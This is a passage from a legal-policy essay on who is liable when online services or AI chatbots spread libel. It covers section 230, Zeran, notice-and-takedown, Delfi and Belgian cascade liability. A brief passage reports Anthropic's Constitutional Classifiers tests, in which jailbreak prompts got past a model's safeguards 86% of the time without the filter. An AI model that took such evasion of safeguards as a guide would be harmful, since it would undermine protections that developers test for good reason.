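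Ain agreed that most bulletin boards should be treated like bookshops. He also approved of a ruling in favour of local television stations that could have stopped a broadcast but didn't. Apple growers had sued the stations over an episode of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The stations had a contractual right to drop the episode, three hours to review it before it aired on the West Coast, and the necessary equipment, and they had occasionally cut other programmes. The judge refused to hold them liable because doing so would have required every local station to have a full-time editorial board.

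A station that could have intervened and never did was therefore safe, while a company that intervened imperfectly was liable for whatever it missed. The *Lunney* judges objected that Ain had punished Prodigy for doing badly something it had no duty to do, and that his rule would discourage the moderation it was meant to encourage. Ain had expected customers to pay extra for a supervised service. That seems optimistic, since the extra would have had to cover libel claims over everything the moderators missed.

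*Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that Prodigy settled by saying it was sorry if the posts had caused injury, which its lawyers insisted was not an apology. Porush, the subject of the posts' warnings, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. A more cautious Prodigy would have deleted those warnings. Congress responded to the ruling in 1996 with section 230, which bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of other people's posts.

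In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.*, an impostor had opened Prodigy accounts in the name of a 15-year-old boy and sent threats to a Boy Scout leader. The lower court held that Prodigy was not the publisher of the threats. It thought it irrelevant that Prodigy could exclude vulgar words from some messages, because Prodigy had not exercised any judgment over the threats. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the result in 1999.

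In the 1998 opinion, the court also remarked that editorial control requires judgment and that "no computer program has such a capacity". That was fair for a program that checked messages against a list of banned words. Companies now use language models as filters, and these can distinguish a threat from a joke, so a company that runs one would have trouble arguing that its system doesn't assess meaning.

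The objection to *Stratton Oakmont* partly applies to AI. If a court already sees an AI answer as the company's own words, a filter adds no new responsibility. But a deployer who uses another company's model might leave out safeguards if adding them made it look like an editor. Courts can avoid this by treating a filter as evidence of care, and its absence as possible evidence of carelessness.

### When to penalise a gatekeeper

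The American law professor Reinier Kraakman gave a general account of this kind of responsibility in *Gatekeepers* (1986). Gatekeeper liability penalises those who could have prevented another's wrong by refusing to cooperate but did not, such as an accountant who signs a fraudulent company's accounts. Kraakman thought that it suits serious wrongs that direct penalties do not deter and that gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent. In his view, the gatekeeper's refusal must also reliably stop the wrong, even if the wrongdoer looks elsewhere for help, and the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect wrongs at a reasonable cost.

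A licensed printer met the condition about refusal fairly well while England had few presses. Prodigy met it poorly because a user it turned away could post on another board. NBC could easily check a script but could not detect an ad lib in time to stop it. A telephone company could detect a slander only by eavesdropping.

Gatekeeper theory fits deliberate misuse of AI better than error. A chatbot that refuses to write a false accusation for a malicious user stops him only if its competitors refuse too, and he can usually turn to an open-weight model. When a chatbot hallucinates, the user has asked an honest question and the model has made the mistake, so there is no wrongdoer to turn away. But a deployer can act as a gatekeeper towards developers. An airline, for example, can refuse to buy a model that produces too many false statements. If airlines have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes,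 developers have a commercial reason to reduce them.

Gatekeeper liability also fails when the gatekeeper refuses too much, as Justice Brennan feared booksellers would. The damage depends on how common bad answers are. Suppose that a share $b$ of answers is harmful, and that a filter catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the good ones. For every harmful answer it catches, the number of good answers it blocks is

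$$\frac{f(1-b)}{r\,b}$$

A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers and blocks 5% of good ones will block one good answer for every two harmful ones if one answer in ten is harmful. If only one in a thousand is harmful, it will block about 55 good answers for each harmful one. So the filter can be a sensible precaution for a chatbot that often gets people's records wrong but a serious nuisance in one that seldom does.

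### What each party can change

| Party | Stage | What it can change | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choosing training data | The texts a model learns from | Poorly for one person, because a model can invent what it never read |
| Developer | Tuning | How often the model guesses, refuses or admits ignorance | Well on average, poorly for any single answer |
| Developer | Running the model on its own servers | Filters, blocked names, suspended customers | Well for a known name or subject |
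| Deployer | Building the service | The model, its instructions, the subjects it may discuss | Fairly well for subjects, less well for accuracy |
| Deployer | Answering each question | The documents retrieved, checks against them, whether to show the answer | Best when a few documents contain the answer |
| User | Writing the prompt | The question, any documents supplied, attempts to evade safeguards | Easily enough to cause an error, rarely enough to rule one out |
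| User | Reading the answer | Whether to check it, act on it or repeat it | Almost completely for their own conduct |

Developers can greatly reduce a model's false statements by tuning it to decline to answer when it is uncertain, though they cannot say which false statements will remain. When OpenAI published *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short and deliberately difficult factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. They gave almost the same share of right answers, 24% and 22%. Newer models have since replaced both, and ordinary questions are easier, so these are not the error rates of a current chatbot.

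A deployer's choices about sources also have a measurable effect. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists graded about 3,000 answers by four AI assistants to news questions. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. These figures are not comparable with the one-in-ten error rate for AI Overviews cited earlier, because the journalists also counted faults such as missing attribution. All four companies were working from much the same news, so differences in how they found and cited it probably explain much of the gap.

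Filters work best when they need only recognise a subject. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested one, aimed mainly at chemical weapons, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 prompts written to get round the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a version that needed less computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

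Filtering libel is harder, because the filter has to check facts such as whether Ashley MacIsaac has a criminal record, and a false sentence about him looks exactly like a true one about somebody else. A company can avoid the problem by blocking a name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT described him as a convicted participant in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. The block protected him but also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anybody else called Brian Hood. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot even block names in that copy.

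Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives an example of how a deployer can give up control. A user asks a chatbot about a school shooting, then asks for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops. If the deployer has designed the chatbot to forget earlier messages, the chatbot will not connect the requests. Hilbert thinks this shifts responsibility from the developer towards the deployer. He would also shift it towards users who deliberately defeat safeguards, unless the safeguards were already inadequate.

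### Tendencies and single sentences

Developers can object that none of this amounts to control over a message. Unlike a newspaper editor, who can delete a line, a developer can only make that kind of line less common. The developer did not choose the sentence about MacIsaac, could not have predicted it, and could have affected it only by changing how the model behaves towards millions of other people.

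Hilbert accepts the description but not the conclusion. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Somebody who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the odds. Hilbert would judge the second maker on whether it could reasonably have chosen safer odds and whether it warned people about the remaining risks. On this view, a party's responsibility increases with how specifically it intended the output.

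Hilbert's argument is a useful answer to the claim that randomness excuses everybody, but it does less to settle who should pay. He can trace every output to a chain of human intentions because somebody chose the training objective, the data and the instructions, but any manufactured thing can be traced to human intentions in the same way. His remarks about warnings also apply better to gamblers than to libel victims. A person who rolls a die can read the warning on the box, but MacIsaac did not request the AI Overview that accused him, and a notice under it could help him only if the people who read the accusation took the notice seriously.

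Kephart's rule in *Summit Hotel* is a more direct answer to the objection. NBC had no control over Jolson's four words, but the court still examined what NBC had done beforehand about the lessee and the script. For an AI answer, the equivalent decisions are the developer's tuning and testing and the deployer's choice of model and sources. Under a fault rule, a company that took reasonable care over those decisions has a good defence if it could not stop a particular sentence.

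The comparison helps some companies more than others. Google's AI Overviews resemble a station's own announcer, for whom Kephart would have held the station liable. An airline that puts a licensed model on its website is closer to J. Walter Thompson, which hired Jolson to speak on a client's behalf and was not a defendant in the appeal. Kephart excused NBC partly because it had no reason to expect the insult. If Jolson had insulted a hotel in one interview out of ten, NBC would have needed a stronger defense than being unable to predict which interview would contain the insult.

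## Notice and immunity: liability that starts with a complaint, or never

NBC had no time to stop Jolson's insult, but a website can delete a libellous post after the victim complains. Lawmakers have limited the liability of intermediaries, the firms that store or pass on other people's words, in two ways. Under notice and takedown, a firm is liable only if it leaves an item up after a complaint. Under an immunity, the firm is not liable even after a complaint, and the victim can sue only the person who wrote the item. American law gives online services an immunity for libel and a takedown procedure for copyright, while the European Union relies on notice for both.

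### Section 230 and Kenneth Zeran

Congress passed section 230 in 1996 to reverse the ruling against Prodigy. Subsection (c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided, which protects the service when it leaves that information up. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable, or that supplies filters to others.

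The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. A site that writes its own article is that article's provider and stays liable for it. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking claims.

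On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the post and used the number for his business. Zeran called AOL the same day. An employee promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and new advertisements appeared over the following days. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). The next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the post on air and urged listeners to call the number, and Zeran received many death threats.

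Zeran sued AOL for reacting too slowly to the posts. He pointed out that Section 230(c)(1) mentions publishers but not distributors. A distributor, such as a bookseller, is liable if it knows of a libel and goes on selling it, and Zeran argued that AOL was liable in the same way because he had told it about the posts.

Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected the argument. He reasoned that libel law counts everybody who spreads a statement as some kind of publisher, so the word "publisher" in the statute covered distributors too. He also predicted that if liability began with notice, AOL would have to investigate complaints from anybody about any message and make a quick legal judgment on each. It would risk a lawsuit by leaving a post up but not by deleting it, so it would delete lawful posts as well. It would also have a reason not to monitor its own boards, because anything its staff saw could count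 as knowledge. Complaining would give anyone who disliked a post what the Fourth Circuit called a "no-cost means" to create the basis for a lawsuit.

The argument about the word "publisher" is the weaker part of the opinion. Congress wanted to reverse a ruling that had treated Prodigy as an editor, and it could have done that without changing the bookseller's rule. Justice Clarence Thomas of the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that courts had read the section too broadly on this point. Wilkinson's predictions are more persuasive, although he had no evidence for them in 1997. Most American courts have followed him.

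Zeran recovered nothing from anyone, as he also lost his suit against the radio station. He said AOL had kept too few records to identify the poster, but the court noted that this issue was not before it. Unlike a printer under the Commons' order of 1642, AOL owed nothing even though it could not name its user.

### Copyright takedowns

Since section 230 does not cover copyright, Congress wrote a separate rule for it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. For a site that stores its users' files, the procedure works as follows:

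1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the copy.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a US court.
4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner has sued the user in the meantime.

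A host that follows these steps is not liable to either the complainant or the person who posted the material, and a person who knowingly lies in a notice can be liable for damages. The host need not search for infringements, but it loses its protection if it ignores facts that make one apparent. The counter-notice partly answers Wilkinson's worry about deletion, because it gives the speaker a way to have the post restored and sends the dispute to a judge. But a host can check a copyright complaint by comparing a film with the copy, and it has no similar way to tell from a post whether a man stole from his employer.

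A rule based on knowledge can expose a company to liability where a rule based on complaints would not. In 2024 Facebook carried advertisements in which Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, seemed to endorse cannabis products that he had always opposed. Arkansas law exempts social media companies that had neither actual nor constructive knowledge of such a misuse. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let his claim proceed (Volokh 2026, *Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward*). One advertisement had linked to a fake Fox News page, and Facebook had carried similar scams before. The judges thought that these facts together could have alerted Meta without any letter from Huckabee. Volokh thinks they could reach the question because that court treats such claims as intellectual property claims, which section 230 does not bar.

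### Notice in Europe

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 covered every kind of illegal content. Under it, a company that only transmits messages is not liable for them. A host is not liable for what users store on its servers if it does not know the material is illegal, or if it promptly removes or blocks the material once it knows. The Directive also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It left most of the procedure to the member states, including how a person should complain and whether the author could object.

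The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept these rules and added a procedure. Hosts must provide an electronic complaint form and tell users why their material was removed. Larger platforms must also hear appeals and suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded complaints. A complaint gives a host knowledge only if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A complaint that merely denies an accusation may therefore not be enough.

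The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, allowed a stricter rule in *Delfi v Estonia* (2015). In January 2006 the Estonian news site Delfi published an article about a ferry company that had damaged the ice roads to the islands. Readers added 185 comments, about 20 of which threatened or abused the man who controlled the company. His lawyers complained about six weeks later, and Delfi deleted the comments the same day. The Estonian courts still ordered it to pay him about €320, ruling that it should have acted before he complained.

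The Strasbourg court held by 15 votes to 2 that this did not violate freedom of expression. Delfi was a commercial publisher that had invited the comments, and only it could delete them. The victim had little chance of identifying the commenters. Most important, the worst comments were hate speech or threats that anybody could recognise as unlawful. In 2016 the court found a violation in a Hungarian case where the comments were merely offensive. A false accusation of theft is harder to recognise than a threat, so *Delfi* offers little support for making hosts find libels on their own.

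The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires platforms for user content to remove intimate images, whether photographs or AI-made fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no way to file a counter-notice. A 48-hour deadline is easier to justify here than for libel, because the person in the image knows whether they consented. But someone could use a false request to remove a newsworthy picture.

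### Collateral censorship

Wilkinson's prediction that AOL would delete too much is an example of what American legal scholars call collateral censorship. The state threatens one party with liability for another's speech, and the first party silences the second to protect itself. Suppose a post earns its host $v$, a complaint leads to a lawsuit with probability $s$, a defence costs $D$, and the court would find the post unlawful with probability $p$ and award $L$. The host is better off deleting the post if

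$$v < s\,(D + pL)$$

If the post earns 50 cents, one complaint in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, and a defence costs $50,000, then the right-hand side is at least $50. The host should then delete the post even if it is certain to win in court. The calculation leaves out the post's value to its author and readers. A newspaper has more reason to defend a story, since it chose the story and depends on its reputation for accuracy.

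Some evidence suggests that hosts behave this way. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on the servers of ten internet providers and sent false copyright complaints. Seven providers removed it. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied automated American takedown requests and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity and that about 4% targeted something other than the work named.

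A ruling of August 2026 also affects the cost of a defence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. A company that fails to have a case dismissed at the start must therefore usually litigate to the end before it can appeal on that point. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the expense alone will drive sites to remove lawful posts. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects the ruling to hurt small services as well as large ones. Both are right about the costs, but a company with a strong defence can still win at the start, and the ruling removes only its chance to appeal immediately if it loses there.

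The main objection to immunity is that it leaves some victims with nobody to sue, as it left Zeran. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a 2025 Delaware case about a girl whose abuser befriended her on Snapchat. The judge held that section 230 barred her claims against all three companies. Goldman thinks the result is correct, because the companies' role was to let two people communicate and the abuser is serving 60 years in prison. That reasoning is weaker when nobody can find the wrongdoer.

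The immunity can also apply after a court has found a post false. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge had ordered Yelp to delete them. The California Supreme Court set the order aside because of section 230. A rule requiring removal only after a judgment would meet most of Wilkinson's objections, since the host would not have to judge the post and a complaint alone would not force its removal, but victims would have to pay for a lawsuit first.

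### Does section 230 cover what an AI system writes?

MacIsaac's false criminal record appeared in none of the articles about the other man, so it is hard to say that anyone but Google provided it. Many American lawyers therefore think that section 230 does not cover text that an AI system composes. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who wrote the section with Ron Wyden when both were in Congress, agrees. Justice Gorsuch suggested much the same from the bench in 2023, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that no court has explicitly extended the section to such text.

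OpenAI did not invoke section 230 against Mark Walters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that the company did not want to risk a damaging precedent when it could win on ordinary libel law. But the California Assembly resolution *CA AR117* complains that technology companies have begun to claim section 230 immunity in court for their own chatbots' output.

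In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, victims of a penny-stock fraud, had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and alleged that Meta's software had generated some of the text and images from the scammers' instructions. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced the language without the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he applied the section in a similar case where the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads the rulings as possibly limiting the protection to text that a model copies word for word from its index or from the user. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

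The best argument for immunity starts with another definition in the statute, which includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" among protected services. Congress therefore expected these services to process other people's words, and a summary is a digest. Courts also say that a service loses its protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If a newspaper falsely reports a conviction and an AI summary repeats the report accurately, the libel came from the newspaper.

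The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, supported this argument in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found an extract with the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The extract came from a law report that printed his case directly after one about child abuse. The court held that section 230 protected Google, whose software had only shortened the page automatically.

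The argument works for a faithful summary but not for an invented accusation, because the definition of software providers settles which companies can claim the protection, not whose information it covers. Every word in O'Kroley's extract came from the law report, while the sentence about MacIsaac was new. A summary that exaggerates a real accusation falls between the two. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*, found that any answer depends closely on how the system works. If courts protected extracts but not inventions, companies would have a reason to make their systems quote more and paraphrase less.

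AI companies also argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers their systems' output. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, agrees that it probably does, though libel law still applies. This defence is hard to reconcile with section 230, because a company using both would be claiming that the same answer was its own speech and somebody else's. A California Assembly analysis quotes Justice Thomas's complaint that social media companies do this.

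As of early December 2026, Congress had not changed section 230 since 2018. In December 2025, senators of both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which would repeal it. A House bill introduced that month would end it on December 31, 2026, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reports Senator Ted Cruz's fear that platforms would censor more to avoid litigation, and Senator Brian Schatz's reply that the present law shields companies from accountability for harm to children. Repeal would affect Facebook much more than ChatGPT, which probably has little protection to lose.

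### Blocking a reported falsehood

If section 230 does not cover AI answers, *Zeran* does not either, and judges can decide what a complaint should require of an AI company. Volokh argues tentatively in *Large Libel Models* that a company might show actual malice if it was told of a particular falsehood its software had invented and refused to act. Companies would then need a procedure for blocking what people report, which he calls notice and blocking. He proposed this in 2023, before Starbuck's complaints to Google gave a court reason to consider the question.

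Volokh thinks the case for blocking is strongest for invented quotations. His example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* is a made-up quotation attributed to a reputable medical source. Readers are likely to trust it, and the company could fairly easily add code to block it.

Some of Wilkinson's objections are weaker when applied to AI companies. AOL would have had to judge whether a stranger's accusation was true. An AI company can ask the easier question of whether its system had any basis for the accusation, and if the system quotes a newspaper article that doesn't contain the quotation, the answer is no. Blocking a claim that the system made up also doesn't silence any author.

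But if there is no author, nobody has a reason to defend a true statement. Suppose a mayor convicted of bribery tells a chatbot company that its chatbot hallucinated the conviction. The company gains almost nothing from one answer about him, so blocking the claim is easier than defending it. The reporter who covered the trial never hears of the complaint, so she cannot send a counter-notice. Companies could reduce this risk by checking the public record before they block a claim and by publishing a list of the complaints they accept from officials.

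In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh recognises that companies afraid of juries would limit what their systems say about real people, and that small competitors might not be able to afford lawyers or insurance. He replies that the law accepts such costs in other industries, and that Congress can grant an immunity if it disagrees.

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) sets out a compromise that would keep section 230 immunity for AI companies unless the victim met several conditions, including showing actual harm and that the company unreasonably failed to act after notice. Under this rule, MacIsaac would have recovered nothing for his cancelled concert, because he could not complain about a summary he had never seen. Any rule under which liability starts with a complaint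 leaves the victim to bear the earlier losses. Under Volokh's proposal, this happens only to public figures, because private people can sue for negligence without complaining first.

### The same accusation in new words

A host that receives a complaint about an accusation in a post can delete the post, but an AI company has to stop its system from repeating the accusation in different words.

European law already has a test that could apply. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Facebook post that insulted the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, holding that national judges may order a host to remove equivalent posts as well as identical ones. An equivalent post must convey essentially the same message as the original, and the host must be able to find it without making its own assessment. By contrast, the American duty to remove "known identical copies" of an intimate image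 would not cover a new fake of the same person.

| What the company does | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the exact words | An invented quotation | Paraphrases and translations |
| Compares each answer with a list of reported accusations | Most rewordings | Misses some, and may block an article that refutes the accusation |
| Blocks the name | All accusations against that person | Also blocks true information and people with the same name |
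| Adds a correction to the input when the name comes up | Most errors in its own service | Has no effect on other services that use the model |
| Alters the model's parameters | Errors in every service that adopts the new version | Rewordings may survive, and old copies remain |

None of these eliminates the risk. If a model makes an accusation in one answer out of 50 and a filter catches 90% of the rewordings, the rate falls to one in 500. If 200 people ask about the man, the chance that at least one sees the accusation drops from 98% to about 33%.

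A court could ask for a test instead of a guarantee. If engineers put $n$ varied questions about the man to the repaired system and the accusation never appears, they can be 95% confident that it would appear in fewer than about $3/n$ of answers to such questions. With 3,000 questions, that is one in a thousand. A company that ran such a test and kept the results would have good evidence that it took the complaint seriously.

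Correcting the model is harder than filtering its answers. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had given a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about that person. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to remove personal data through knowledge editing, which changes a model's parameters. When Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested such edits on an older model, they could still recover the "deleted" facts in 38% of attempts. An invented conviction is harder to remove this way, because the model may never have stored it as a fact. It may have learned only that local news often links names with crimes.

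With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the correction may not last. Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied methods that make a model forget chosen texts. The models retained about 21% of the material on average, but 83% after the researchers compressed them to the size many people use on home computers. The site that distributes the model is a host and could delete the file, but that would remove the whole model for everyone to stop one accusation.

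A complaint about an open-weight model should therefore go first to the deployer, which can filter its own service even if it cannot retrain the model. The developer could still publish a list of known false accusations for deployers to block. A deployer that ignored such a list would be in much the same position as Mudie's library, which overlooked the publisher's notices.

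## Cascade liability: one answerable person at a time

Cascade liability fixes the order of blame in advance, whereas under a notice rule liability starts with a complaint. The law lists the people behind a publication, usually the author, publisher, printer and distributor, and the victim or prosecutor must start at the top. They may move down only if they cannot identify or reach anybody higher up, and once one person is held liable, nobody further down can be.

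Under cumulative liability, by contrast, everyone who helped to publish a libel is liable for it, and the victim may sue them all at once. In 1987 three judges and an advocate-general of the Antwerp Court of Appeal sued two journalists on the Belgian magazine *Humo* for one franc each. According to the legal database Lexploria, they also sued the magazine's editor, publisher, legal representative, printer and distributor. Even when the sum is token, a printer who has to hire a lawyer over one issue may well want to read the next before printing it.

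### The Belgian rule of 1831

From 1815 to 1830 Belgium belonged to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, which promised a free press but held authors, publishers, printers and distributors liable together. *Dommages-intérêts et visite domiciliaire en matière de presse*, the explanatory text that Coomans, Debaets and colleagues wrote for an 1864 bill, reprints a long list of the resulting prosecutions that the deputy Charles de Brouckère read out in parliament. In 1821 the authorities pursued the newspaper *Le Vrai Libéral* over articles about Naples, Piedmont and France, and eventually treated its writers, publisher, printer and owner as joint offenders. In 1827 an ordinary print worker stood trial. Prosecutors in Liège left the printer alone once they knew the author, while those in Brussels charged everybody.

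After the revolution of 1830, a National Congress wrote a constitution for the new state. De Brouckère told it that treating printers as accomplices would create a censorship by printers "a hundred times more harmful" to freedom than the government's, as Nounckele (2008) reports in *La responsabilité en cascade des journalistes (art. 25 de la Constitution)*, a law student's prize-winning paper. De Brouckère was describing what American scholars now call collateral censorship. The Congress therefore provided that if the author is known and lives in Belgium, "neither the publisher, nor the printer, nor the distributor can be prosecuted", in the translation by Ombelet, Kuczerawy and Valcke (2016), in *Supervising Automated Journalists in the Newsroom*. The clause is now in article 25 of the Constitution. Nounckele describes how the order works:

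1. The author answers alone if they lived in Belgium when the text appeared, even if they have since moved abroad.
2. If there is no such author, the publisher answers. A publisher may choose this position by refusing to name the author, but the victim may still try to prove who wrote the text.
3. The printer comes next. In a criminal case he remains a defendant until the jury has found that somebody else is the author.
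4. The distributor comes last. The term covers booksellers, and also billposters, street criers and singers.

One member of the Congress objected to the later steps. He argued that nobody punishes an innocent man because the murderer has escaped, so nobody should punish a printer because the author has fled. The Congress kept the steps anyway. Another member, Devaux, remarked that society asked for only one victim. This frankly describes the scheme, which guarantees a defendant, though not necessarily the guiltiest person. Like the earlier laws that made printers put their names on books, it depends on somebody being within reach. But it frees the printer as soon as officials can find the author, whereas Tudor printers were liable because officials could find them.

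One member of the Congress also asked what a court should do if a man of straw (*homme de paille*) falsely claimed to be the author. The answer was that the jury would first decide whether he had written the text and only then whether he was guilty.

Nobody knows how well the rule protects writers. Dirk Voorhoof, a Belgian professor of media law, said at a Senate colloquium that he knew of no empirical study showing that it prevents censorship by publishers. He added that the Scandinavian countries, which hold the chief editor responsible, alone or with others, ranked above Belgium for press freedom (Sénat de Belgique, *La liberté de la presse au 21e siècle*, 2019). The comparison is crude because many other things affect such rankings, but it does show that a country can have a very free press without making the author the first person liable.

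### Suing the printer instead

In 1861 the Catholic newspaper *Le Journal de Bruxelles* insulted Charles Rogier, the Liberal who led the government. As *Rogier versus Jottrand* (2021) recounts, Rogier sued the paper's printer in tort, the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongs, and won considerable damages. The Belgian Constitution reserved press offences for juries, but professional judges heard civil claims. Lucien Jottrand, a lawyer who had helped write the Constitution, argued that a jury had to decide the civil side as well. The Brussels Court of Appeal and the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court, rejected his argument.

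In 1847 Rogier told parliament that he was astonished at how patiently the press put up with civil suits. A later bill in the Chambre des Représentants lists him among the supporters of a proposal that year to stop them. The bill that Coomans and colleagues introduced in 1864 would have barred any award of damages over a printed text until a jury had convicted the defendant. They pointed out that nobody had brought a civil suit against the press under Dutch rule, so the Congress had no reason to forbid one.

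Rogier's suit exposed the printer to liability, though the Congress had wanted to protect printers most. A printer escapes liability only if the author is known, so he is at risk when a newspaper keeps its writers anonymous. According to the study of the case, the ruling created a risk of private censorship.

Belgian lawyers then argued over whether the cascade applied to civil claims. Those who thought it did not pointed to the word "prosecuted". Their opponents answered that a printer who fears damages will censor as readily as one who fears prison. The second argument is stronger, because criminal press cases had almost disappeared. Ombelet and colleagues note that Belgian prosecutors had taken only two to a jury since the Second World War. In 1996 the Court of Cassation ruled that the cascade limits both kinds of liability. It overturned a judgment ordering a publisher to pay one franc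 alongside an author who was known, lived in Belgium and was already a party to the case.

In Belgium, the employer, not the employee, is normally liable for an occasional slight mistake at work. Some courts tried to extend this protection to journalists by following the cascade to the author and then passing liability to the employer. In 2006 Belgium's constitutional court held that this would defeat article 25. A reporter is therefore personally liable for a small error made under deadline pressure, while the company that set the deadline is not. Nounckele reports that journalists had to buy expensive insurance, and that some lawyers feared journalists would start to censor themselves. The 1831 rule was written for independent writers who hired printers, and it works badly when the publisher employs the writer.

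Publishers remain liable for their own faults, and in 2000 the Court of Cassation accepted that sensational advertising for an article could be such a fault. A publisher that helps to write or alter a text also counts as a co-author, so it is safest if it leaves the text alone, even when careful editing would have removed the libel. The American decision in *Prodigy* created the same incentive on different legal grounds.

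### Other countries, other orders

| Law | Who answers first | Who answers next | The writer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1831 | The author | Publisher, printer, distributor | First in line |
| France, 1881 (criminal cases) | The publication's manager or the publisher | Author, printer, seller | Also punishable, as an accomplice |
| Germany, 1874 | The responsible editor | Publisher, printer, distributor, for negligence | Also punishable, under ordinary criminal law |
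| Sweden, 1949 (newspapers and magazines) | The responsible publisher | Owner, printer, distributor | Free, apart from a few grave offences |
| England and Wales, 2013 | Author, editor or commercial publisher | Anyone else, if a claim against those three is impracticable | One of the first three |

France's press law of 1881 makes the person who decides to publish liable ahead of the writer. A prosecutor can charge the writer as an accomplice in the same trial, so more than one person may be convicted, and the newspaper's owner must cover any damages. Nounckele reports a proposal for Belgium to adopt the French order of liability but extend it to civil claims, partly because a publisher usually has more money than a journalist.

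The German press law of 1874 required every periodical to print the name of a responsible editor. Courts treated him as the offender unless special circumstances ruled that out. Publishers, printers and distributors faced a lesser charge of negligence. Each could escape it by proving due care or by naming someone a German court could reach, either the author or a person earlier in the list, so each had a reason to inform on those before him.

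Sweden comes closest to having a single answerable person. The owner of a newspaper appoints a responsible publisher, usually the chief editor, who must have the power to stop anything from appearing. The law presumes that this person knew of and approved every line, so they cannot plead ignorance. Because the responsible publisher answers for the content, the police have little reason to look for the reporter or the source, and the constitution generally forbids officials to try. But the responsible publisher also has complete power over what reporters may print. Sweden accepts this control within the newspaper to protect it from outside control, whereas Belgium tried to free the writer from everybody further along the chain.

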